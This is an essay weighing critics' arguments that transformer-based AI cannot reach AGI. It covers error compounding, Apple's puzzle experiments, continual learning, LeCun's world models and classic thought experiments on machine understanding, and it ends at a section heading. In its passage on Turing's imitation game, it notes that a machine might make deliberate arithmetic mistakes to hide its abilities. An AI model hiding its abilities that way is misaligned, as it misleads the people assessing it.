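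Errors did accumulate in earlier models, as *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) confirmed by measuring them. The formula itself is also correct, given its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

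The share of answers that are entirely correct depends greatly on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps. If it misreads one problem in a hundred and gets every step of that problem wrong, but makes no other errors, 99% of its answers are entirely correct, whereas if it makes exactly one error in every answer, none are. The average error rate is 1% in both cases. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, similarly finds that how fast reliability falls depends on how strongly the tokens of an answer are related to one another.

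The error rate isn't constant either. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most errors happen at a small number of key tokens, where the model makes a real choice, and that the rest of the text is fairly safe. This clustering helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, because the chance of a correct answer depends on the total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and that the other tokens each have a rate of 0.001%. The answer is correct 81% of the time. An answer ten times as long with only twice as many key tokens is correct 61% of the time, compared with 12% if every token carried the average risk of the original answer. Whether the number of key tokens really grows this slowly must depend on the task.

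Recovery from errors makes the biggest difference. Reasoning models often write that an earlier step was wrong and go back to it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the damage. In the long run, it is on track about 91% of the time (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01)), however long the text gets. Under LeCun's formula, its chance of still being correct after 1,000 steps would be about 1 in 23,000.

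A reliable check from outside the model helps too. If 37% of a model's attempts at a program are correct and a set of tests can identify a correct one, ten independent attempts include at least one success 99% of the time. This doesn't work when nobody can write a good test. Neither checking nor backtracking can undo a payment or email that a model has already sent.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, appeared to provide experimental evidence of a hard limit. It tested models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles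 the number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered without long written reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight, which takes 255.

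Even when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, so the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same puzzle size.

A constant chance of error on each move can't fully explain this. With eight disks, failures typically came around move 40. An error rate of one in 40 would have spoiled more than half of the five-disk solutions, but nearly all of those were correct. Claude even failed sooner with 12 disks than with ten. The chance of a mistake on each move evidently depended on the size of the whole puzzle.

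*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the design of Apple's experiment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but Apple scored those cases as failures. Long Hanoi solutions could also exceed the output limit, and one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

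Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Apple's revised paper dropped the impossible cases along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. His point about output limits is weaker. At his own estimate of ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. He acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. That doesn't explain the wrong moves Apple found early in the solutions.

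The program is good evidence that the models knew the algorithm, but it is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it is a different task from carrying out its steps by hand. Shojaee and colleagues had barred tools for this reason, comparing their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand although software could give the answer instantly. That is reasonable if the aim is to test the model's own reasoning, though an employer would usually prefer the program.

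Later tests confirmed part of each side's case. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles with a boat for four, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found a Hanoi limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

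A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used fairly small models without special training in reasoning. A program asked for one move at a time and gave the model only the information it needed for that move. It collected answers from separate calls until one answer was k votes ahead of any other, and threw out badly formatted replies, which were more likely to be wrong. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

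1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

If p is 99% and the required lead is three votes, the chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 34%. A lead of four votes raises it to 99%. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero.

The method requires someone to divide the task into small steps first, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi and hard for a research project. Voting also fails when most calls make the same mistake. The program then passes on the wrong result, and the next call is unlikely to detect the error because it has no record of earlier moves. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of long puzzles, calls this kind of problem a "no-recovery bottleneck".

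### From a single pass to a whole system

The TC⁰ limit matters most when a model must answer immediately. It also restricts each step of written reasoning, because the work between one token and the next must fit into one pass. But with enough steps, a transformer-based system can in principle solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Tools make this more efficient, since a model can write a short program instead of imitating a computer token by token.

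The whole system still has limited time, money and memory, and it can make mistakes that nobody catches. It may also lack information it needs. Majumdar argues that every task has a limit on how reliable any model can be, because the context doesn't fully determine the right answer. A person with the same information would face the same limit. People also use paper for long calculations, and few could write out the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. If AGI means matching people, limits that people share don't count against the system.

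Recent models can also finish software tasks that take a person about a week. If such a task took 100,000 tokens and a model succeeded half the time, its error rate under LeCun's formula would be about 0.0007% per token. Either the models have become that accurate or, more plausibly, they recover from many of their errors. In both cases, exponential decay hasn't kept them from finishing long tasks.

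Apple's experiments tested models that could write out their reasoning but had no tools, a setup between a single pass and a whole system. The collapse was real, but it can't have come from a limit on what transformers can compute. Choosing the next move in the Tower of Hanoi takes only a simple calculation. A transformer with suitable weights could write out the moves correctly until it ran out of room, but training had not given these models such weights.

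## Can systems trained this way learn as people do?

A transformer with suitable weights could carry out almost any calculation that an ordinary computer can. Developers still have to find those weights, and several of the researchers who left frontier labs doubt that present training methods will do it. Critics who raise this kind of objection may be making one of three predictions. The first is that present methods will stop short of AGI however much developers spend. The second is that AGI will be delayed because somebody has to make a discovery first. The third is that present methods will reach AGI but use more data and computing power than a better method would. Critics often make the first prediction but offer evidence for the third.

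### Learning from few examples

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He meant that models need far more examples than people do and that what they learn in one setting carries over less reliably to another.

Language models train on far more words than people encounter. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, estimates that a typical model trains on about 20 trillion words. A child who hears and reads 30,000 words a day would encounter about 164 million by the age of 15, so the model has had about 120,000 times as many. Sutskever grants that a 15-year-old knows much less than the model, but he thinks teenagers know what they do know more deeply and don't make the model's mistakes.

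Sutskever illustrates poor generalisation with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that companies choose training tasks with the benchmarks they will publish in mind. A model could then score very well on tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

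One reply is that evolution has already done much of the learning for people. Sutskever accepts this for sight, hearing and movement. He thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although children that age spend most of their time at home looking at the same few things. But our distant ancestors didn't need algebra or programming, and people learn those quickly too. He concludes that people probably also have a better learning method. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because algebra and programming may draw on much older abilities that evolution could have supplied, such as language, planning and a sense of space.

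Part of the better method may be a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before a program marks the result, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A model might follow a bad idea for a proof for 10,000 steps before failing. With a good value function, it could detect the problem and learn to avoid the idea after only 1,000 steps. Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function and that emotions help to shape it. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear.

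Sutskever told Patel, though, that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly. He believes that some deeper principle explains why people generalise so well, but he declined to describe his ideas about it because companies no longer discuss such things openly. He also said that neurons may do more computing than scientists think, which would make the human method harder to copy.

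The best reply to Sutskever is that a developer pays for training once and can then copy the model as often as it likes. If a million copies share 120,000 childhoods' worth of reading, each accounts for about an eighth of a childhood's worth. By that measure, the model needs less reading than a person does. Reinforcement learning also lets developers create more practice material, since a program can continuously generate new coding problems and mark the attempts.

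This reply works only where the examples exist or a program can make them. The head of a research group may choose its main direction a few dozen times in a career, and often has to wait years to find out whether a choice was right. Money can't buy a million more such decisions. Sutskever's objection therefore implies a higher cost for coding and much of mathematics, but for work with few examples and slow or unclear results, it may imply that present methods will stall. He expects them to "go some distance and then peter out". But he also takes human learning as proof that a better method is possible, so even on his view AGI would be delayed rather than permanently blocked.

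### Why the weights stay fixed

Sutskever imagines a capable machine as a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that goes out and learns to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than one that already knows how to do every job. He pointed out that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it through continual learning. Patel guessed that a new employee at Sutskever's company probably becomes productive after about six months. A language model has no equivalent period of learning, because its weights don't change over those six months.

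The obvious solution is to keep training the model while people use it, but new lessons can damage old ones. Suppose a toy model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, and the model has learned that the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2. Now it has to learn that the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. The second weight has no effect on this answer, so training leaves it alone and raises the first weight to 3. The new answer is right, but the inputs 1 and 1 now give 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have produced both right answers, but training on the new example alone can't find them because that example contains no information about the old answer.

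In a large model each weight contributes to many abilities, so training on one company's accounts might make the model worse at French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing old examples in with the new ones, which in the toy model would pull the weights towards 3 and −1. But a frontier model's old examples amount to trillions of tokens, too many to train on again each evening. Developers can also penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, or leave the main network alone and train a small add-on, but the more they protect what the model already knows, the less it can learn.

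Forgetting is only one reason to leave weights alone. One set of weights may serve millions of people, so a model that learned from one customer's documents might reveal them to another. Users could also teach it bad habits on purpose. And if the weights changed every day after release, the company could rely less on the safety tests it ran beforehand.

Test-time training avoids much of this by making the changes temporary. Suppose a user gives the model a new kind of puzzle with four solved examples. A program hides the solution to one example, has the model predict it from the other three, and adjusts a small set of weights according to the error. It does the same with each of the other examples, and with variations such as mirror images. After a few rounds, the model attempts the real puzzle. The program then discards the adjusted weights, so the model retains nothing it learned. The method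 has worked well on the ARC puzzles, but it requires a small training run for every problem.

Some researchers build the updating into the network by giving a layer a small set of weights that change as the model reads. These weights serve as a memory of the text so far, much like the added module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested. Someone still has to decide which changes to keep once the text ends.

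For many purposes, developers don't need to update a model's weights. A model learns fast within its context window, and can, for example, use a made-up word correctly after reading one definition. If an office job involves reading and writing 25,000 tokens a day, a window of a million tokens holds 40 working days. Six months of work, or about 125 working days, would need a window about three times as large. When the work exceeds the window, the harness can let the model write notes and search them later.

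Notes can help a model remember anything that can be put into words, such as a customer's billing address or the reason an experiment failed. They work less well for skills such as an editor's sense of when a sentence sounds wrong, which comes from reading thousands of manuscripts and which few editors could explain in writing. The model also has to realise that a relevant note exists. Companies can also pass on experience, more slowly, by training the next model on records of the last one's work. The lessons then arrive months late and go into everyone's model, though often only one user needed them.

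Without continual learning, transformer-based systems cost more to use for jobs whose knowledge fits into notes. Jobs that people can learn only through long practice in one place will probably be out of their reach until lasting updates work reliably. The lack of continual learning is a permanent barrier only if a transformer-based system is defined as one with fixed weights, because nothing in the transformer's design prevents developers from updating the weights.

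Sutskever has yet to show his own alternative publicly. He co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, partly to test his ideas about generalisation. Two years later it had published no research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report. SSI has not lacked money or chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its funding at $7 billion, and in July it gained access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform, as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported. An investor said that SSI planned to release its first model in August. Around the same time, a rumour spread that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. By late November 2026 SSI had still released no model. This is only weak evidence against his ideas,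 since he always meant to avoid the pressure of frequent releases, but it means the public can't yet test them.

### Experience instead of imitation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks the problem starts with pretraining. In his view, an intelligent system has goals, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Pretraining instead teaches a model to predict what a person would write next. If the writer was wrong about what happens to a dropped glass, training still penalizes the model for not predicting the mistake. Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that he doubted that imitation was even a good starting point for learning from experience.

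His side's famous success is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play Go better than any person just by playing against itself, without studying a single human game. But Go has simple rules and an undisputed winner, and a beginner who plays at random still wins some games against another random player. A network that writes by picking at random from 50,000 tokens will produce one particular 20-token line of code about once in 10^94 attempts, so reinforcement learning would have practically nothing to reward. Learning by imitation first gets the model to the point where some of its attempts succeed.

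Since about 2024, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has also given language models a limited kind of experience. Sutton could fairly reply that this experience consists mostly of exercises and ends when the model is released, while an animal keeps learning from the world all its life. His objection is then largely the same as the one about fixed weights, and it too suggests a delay in reaching AGI.

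The critics disagree on how to fix this. Sutton wants far more learning from trial and error. LeCun advises researchers on his slides to abandon reinforcement learning except when planning has failed to produce the predicted outcome.

### Does text carry enough about the world?

LeCun believes that a model trained on text alone will never reach human level, and he often supports this by comparing the data that a model and a small child receive. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, or 57.6 million seconds, and about two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain. LeCun multiplies the seconds by the number of fibres and the data each fibre carries per second to estimate how much visual data the child receives. He did this calculation in a 2024 lecture and again in April 2026, and got very different results.

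| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes | 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes |
| Total text | 20 trillion bytes | 90 trillion bytes |
| Data per nerve fibre | 10 bytes a second | 1 byte a second |
| Total through the eyes | 1,100 trillion bytes | 110 trillion bytes |
| Child's data compared with the model's | About 55 times as much | About 1.2 times as much |

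LeCun first put the data a child takes in at about 55 times the text used to train a language model. Two years later, his figures for the two were almost equal, because he had cut his estimate for each nerve fibre to a tenth and his figure for the text had grown four and a half times. His conclusion stayed the same. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he was still making the comparison in November, with about 100 trillion bytes on each side.

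Equal totals can't show that one source of data is inadequate. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at the bedroom wall for an hour receives more than seven billion bytes by LeCun's method, nearly all of them repeating what came before. LeCun says blind children learn through touch, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. But touch presumably supplies much less data than sight, and blind children still grow up with ordinary intelligence, which suggests that the number of bytes isn't what matters.

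LeCun's better argument is that text leaves out much of what everyone can see, such as how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, because people seldom write it down. But text can convey more of this than he once thought, since chatbots learned from it what happens to an object on a moving table. Developers also train the leading models of 2026 on images and sound, though it is still unclear whether the usual training method works on such data.

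LeCun thinks training a network to predict every pixel of a video doesn't work, because most of what happens in a video is unpredictable. Suppose a glass shatters and a splinter flies left or right with equal probability. A network that must give each pixel a single brightness, and is trained to minimize squared error, does best by drawing a half-faded splinter on each side. With thousands of splinters, the prediction becomes a blur.

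LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It uses encoders, networks that turn a stretch of video into a vector. One encoder processes what has happened so far, and another processes what happens next. A predictor then predicts the second vector from the first, and training reduces the distance between the prediction and the actual vector. If the encoders drop the position of each splinter but keep the fact that there is broken glass on the floor, the predictor can predict the second vector accurately.

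The encoders could now turn every video into the same vector, which would make every prediction perfect but uninformative. One remedy adds a penalty that forces the vectors to vary widely from video to video. Another makes one encoder a slowly changing copy of the other. LeCun conceded in 2024 that researchers didn't fully understand why the copying works.

When the predictor is used to control a robot, it also receives a proposed action. A program can then try out many sequences of actions on the predictor, without moving the robot, and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun contrasts this with agents based on language models, which he thinks choose actions without first predicting their effects. That contrast is too sharp for models that write out the likely consequences of a plan and revise the plan before acting.

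The best evidence for JEPA comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. LeCun reports that it learned from a million hours of video. Researchers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings and used it to control robot arms in two labs that had supplied none of the data. The arms could pick up objects and put them where a picture showed they should go, according to the summary quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. In other tests, V-JEPA models could flag physically impossible events in videos.

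French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) describes these as models from AMI Labs, the company LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta. Several of the people behind them now work there, but they did this work at Meta. In April 2026 LeCun also presented LeWorldModel, a newer JEPA system that can plan, and some uses in biology and medicine. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University's (2026) account of his lecture. It has publicly shown a promising line of research, but not a general system that does a wide range of jobs better than language models do.

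Other developers have built models of the physical world using methods LeCun advises against. In September World Labs released a model that generates images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as a transformer that performs better when trained with more computing power. It can produce up to a minute of sharp video and keep the scene consistent as the camera moves. It also uses diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into one possible outcome, so it doesn't have to average all the outcomes into a blur. LeCun replies that video generators make up plausible details. That matters for planning because a robot needs to know what its push will do, and a convincing video of what it might do isn't enough. Still, Atlas is hard to reconcile with the claim on his slides that such models "simply do not work" on this kind of data.

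LeCun also overstated his case in July 2026, when he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and sensor signals. Connecting V-JEPA 2 to a language model gave the best results for its size on several tests of answering questions about videos, according to the summary on Language Log. V-JEPA 2 processed the video, but the language model was useful because it turned the result into correct answers.

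LeCun often points out that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without practice and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. The gap he describes may well be a lasting limit for systems trained only on text. For transformer-based systems in the broad sense, it is at most a delay, since V-JEPA itself uses transformers and developers can train on as much video as they like. How much the delay matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system could automate all white-collar work, and so count as TED-AI, without doing any physical work. Physical work is harder to ignore under a literal reading of OpenAI's charter.

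Physical understanding might also matter for abstract work. IT之家 links LeCun's view to a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who thinks AI systems need simulated physical experience before they can make creative leaps in deriving formulas or writing code. The hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 are evidence against this as a general rule.

### Is the transformer just the design that got there first?

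Tworek objects to the design of the network. The Decoder reported that, after leaving OpenAI, he said all the major labs were optimising the same transformer technology and selling products that barely differed. He doubts that the transformer is the best possible design and thinks researchers have seldom given a replacement a serious trial. Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer, has similarly complained that because transformers work so well, everyone concentrates on small improvements to them.

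Sutskever told Patel that the industry's faith in scale had "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas. He doesn't think testing a new idea requires an enormous computer. None of the first transformer experiments used more than 64 GPUs, which he roughly guessed would equal two modern ones. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only because it kept working as researchers made it bigger. A rival would have to do the same, and each larger test costs more.

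A new design would also have to compete with the years engineers have spent tuning transformers. Suppose it needs half as many calculations as a transformer to reach the same result, but runs at a third of the speed because the chips' software was written for transformers. Training then takes one and a half times as long, and a lab in a hurry will drop it. Commercial pressure can therefore keep an inferior design in use for a long time.

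Researchers have seriously tested at least one alternative to the transformer, Mamba. AI21 Labs used it in Jamba but kept some attention layers. Mamba's fixed-size summary of earlier text has to leave things out, while an attention layer can still look up a phone number from 50,000 tokens earlier if a user asks for it.

Even if Tworek is right, a better design doesn't imply that the transformer will fail. Suppose someone finds a design that needs only a tenth of the computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so the transformer would reach the same performance about a year later. The gap would be much larger if the new design also improved faster with scale. Under the 2020 scaling law, halving a model's prediction penalty takes about a million times as much computing power. If the exponent in that law were −0.10 instead of −0.05, it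 would take only about a thousand times as much. Matching the new design with a transformer could then become impractical, though nobody has publicly demonstrated such a design at frontier scale.

The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that Tworek's new company is developing learning algorithms and designs that scale better than transformers. The company also wants to automate its own research, with small teams directing AI agents. Those agents will presumably run on transformers at first, so Tworek is assuming that today's systems can help find their successor. Kokotajlo's short timeline relies on the same assumption.

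### Agents improved anyway

AI agents got much better at long tasks from late 2025, though nobody had clearly solved any of these problems first. The models were still transformers initially trained to imitate human text. They needed vast amounts of training data, and their weights stayed fixed after release. Yet Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within two months of listing what they lacked, and by November 2026 the leading models could finish software tasks that take a person a week. A model that kept swapping one bug for another, as in Sutskever's example, would rarely finish such tasks.

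Developers seem to have worked around the gaps. They gave models more practice on problems that a program can mark, let them reason for longer, and had them keep notes. This is what one would expect if the gaps meant that progress took more resources. It is also evidence against the view that progress would stop near the abilities of 2025. It doesn't refute Sutskever, who said that present methods would keep improving for some time. But he didn't say how far they would get, so his forecast of a stall is hard to test.

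The failures that remain fit the critics' account better. The AI manager in Stockholm ordered eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and METR's staff found that none of the tests designed by models were useful. Neither task comes with thousands of examples or can be marked automatically. If models improve at such work as quickly as they improved at coding, the gap in generalisation will have mattered mainly because it made training expensive. If they improve only where a program can mark the answers, someone will have to discover how people learn from so few examples before AGI is possible, and reaching it around 2027 or 2028 will depend on AI helping to make that discovery.

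## Must a system understand to count as AGI?

One critic might accept that AI will soon do all the intellectual work that people do, but deny that it will be AGI because it won't understand anything. Another might expect AI to fail at much of that work because it lacks understanding. People often conflate these views. Both hold that AGI requires understanding, but only the second predicts that a lack of understanding will limit what AI can do.

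| Claim | What follows if it is true | Effect on when AI can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding is part of what "AGI" means | A system that can do everything people do may still not deserve the name | None |
| AGI-level performance requires understanding | Methods that don't produce understanding will stall below that level | Possibly a long delay |
| Understanding is a further fact that performance leaves open | A system that passes every test may still understand nothing | None |

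Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will match people at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and a 40% chance that such a system would understand what it was doing. If the definition of AGI includes understanding, the forecast for AGI by 2030 is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Someone who wants to know when AI could do their job should still use the 50%, unless the work itself requires understanding.

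If AGI-level performance requires understanding, systems without it should do well on tasks that resemble their training examples and badly in new situations, and more examples of the same kind shouldn't close the gap. Whether the requirement is plausible depends on the sense of "understanding". Functional understanding consists of abilities, so AGI-level performance requires it almost by definition. Whether performance also requires an internal model is an open question about how systems work. It is harder to see why proving a theorem or planning a budget would require a feeling of insight.

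Two of the claims also conflict. If AGI-level performance requires understanding, then performing at that level is enough to show that a system understands. A critic who says that AI will never manage a task without understanding, and later says that it managed the task but still doesn't understand, has switched claims. A critic can hold both only by saying that performance without understanding is conceivable but that nobody could build such a system.

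Bakshi treats his requirements, including the grounding of symbols in the world, as conditions for performance. He keeps a requirement only if a system without it couldn't become competent in some substantial class of domains, and he makes five predictions that experiments could disprove. Some of his support for grounding doesn't meet this standard. He notes that an agent whose symbols aren't connected to the shared world couldn't be a witness or a party to a contract, but this concerns legal standing rather than performance, since a system that can't sign a contract may still be able to draft one.

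### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to avoid this kind of dispute. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

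Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. He also didn't think that failing the game proved much, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does.

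The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that a machine that wrote a sonnet would also have to feel the emotions behind it and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this would mean nobody could know that anyone else thinks, a problem people normally avoid through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an examiner asking the machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, it adds, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Examiners use such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

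This is a good test of functional understanding, though Turing didn't claim it would explain consciousness. A short chat with an average judge is a much weaker test. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

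The game can also reward a machine for hiding what it can do. Turing expected a well-designed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. Work-based definitions of AGI avoid both problems, because a system has to finish the job and gains nothing by doing it badly.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that the man hadn't eaten the hamburger, even though that wasn't in the story.

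Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The rules work so well that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running a program does, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that no program by itself can produce understanding, because it supplies rules for handling symbols but doesn't give them any meaning.

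The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

That answer is weaker than it looks. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console. The imitated console is entirely part of the laptop, but it can play games that the laptop's operating system can't. In the same way, something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese although he doesn't. Searle considered this and said that the Chinese part would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But rules that could handle any question about hamburgers would have to connect the symbol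 for a hamburger with those for eating, burning and paying. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether a rich enough set of connections amounts to understanding, which is the point in dispute.

Searle's Chinese Room argument also relies on an intuition about a man following instructions in a book. GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion arithmetic steps to produce one token. At one step a second, Searle would need about 11,000 years for each token. People have no experience of anything like this, so their sense that nothing in the room could understand Chinese may not be reliable.

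Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle answered that he could be inside the robot too. Some of the symbols would now come from the camera and others would move the arms, but he wouldn't know that and would still see only meaningless shapes. He added that anyone who makes this reply accepts part of his case, since they agree that handling symbols isn't enough without a connection to the world. By his reasoning, training a model on images wouldn't give it understanding either. His answer again assumes that the system understands only what he understands.

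Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and expected that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. But he denied that a program simulating every firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons would understand Chinese. His objection therefore applies equally to a transformer, to LeCun's alternative and to anything else that is supposed to understand just by running a program, so it gives no reason to prefer one design to another. It also doesn't imply that AGI-level performance is far off, since Searle assumed that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's.

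### A machine that looks up its answers

Block reached a more limited conclusion in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. They might base the machine's side on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the user replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and repeats the process.

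The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, he credited the programmer who had thought of the pun. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play chess. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Unlike Searle, he didn't object to computers as such. He also thought that Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could be just as intelligent.

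Nobody could build this machine. Block assumed for the sake of argument that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence means.

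That is a fair defence of his conclusion, but forecasters are concerned with machines that people can build. GPT-3's weights can't store anything close to 10^1500 conversations. To respond sensibly to so many, a real system needs a method that covers many cases at once. Block's example therefore gives some support to the idea that AGI-level performance requires an internal model, but doesn't prove it, because the method might be a large collection of shortcuts. Block suggested that a limited store of conversations combined with Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test.

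*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. That behaviour has at least one obvious weakness, since the machine couldn't discuss this morning's news unless the programmers kept adding to the list. Block had already replied that an intelligent person stranded on an island couldn't discuss it either.

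*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that predict how far an object falls. The first looks up past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The second calculates the distance as half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding consists of test performance, the first program understands falling objects better. But if performance is only evidence of understanding, the second may understand them better despite its lower score.

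The two programs differ on new questions. For a fall of 3.7 seconds, the equation gives about 67 metres, while a table without that entry gives nothing. Someone who cares only about performance therefore also has a reason to prefer the equation. Chen and colleagues point out that AI researchers already tend to think this way, since they use scores on a finite set of questions to infer a more general ability.

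### The octopus and the parrot

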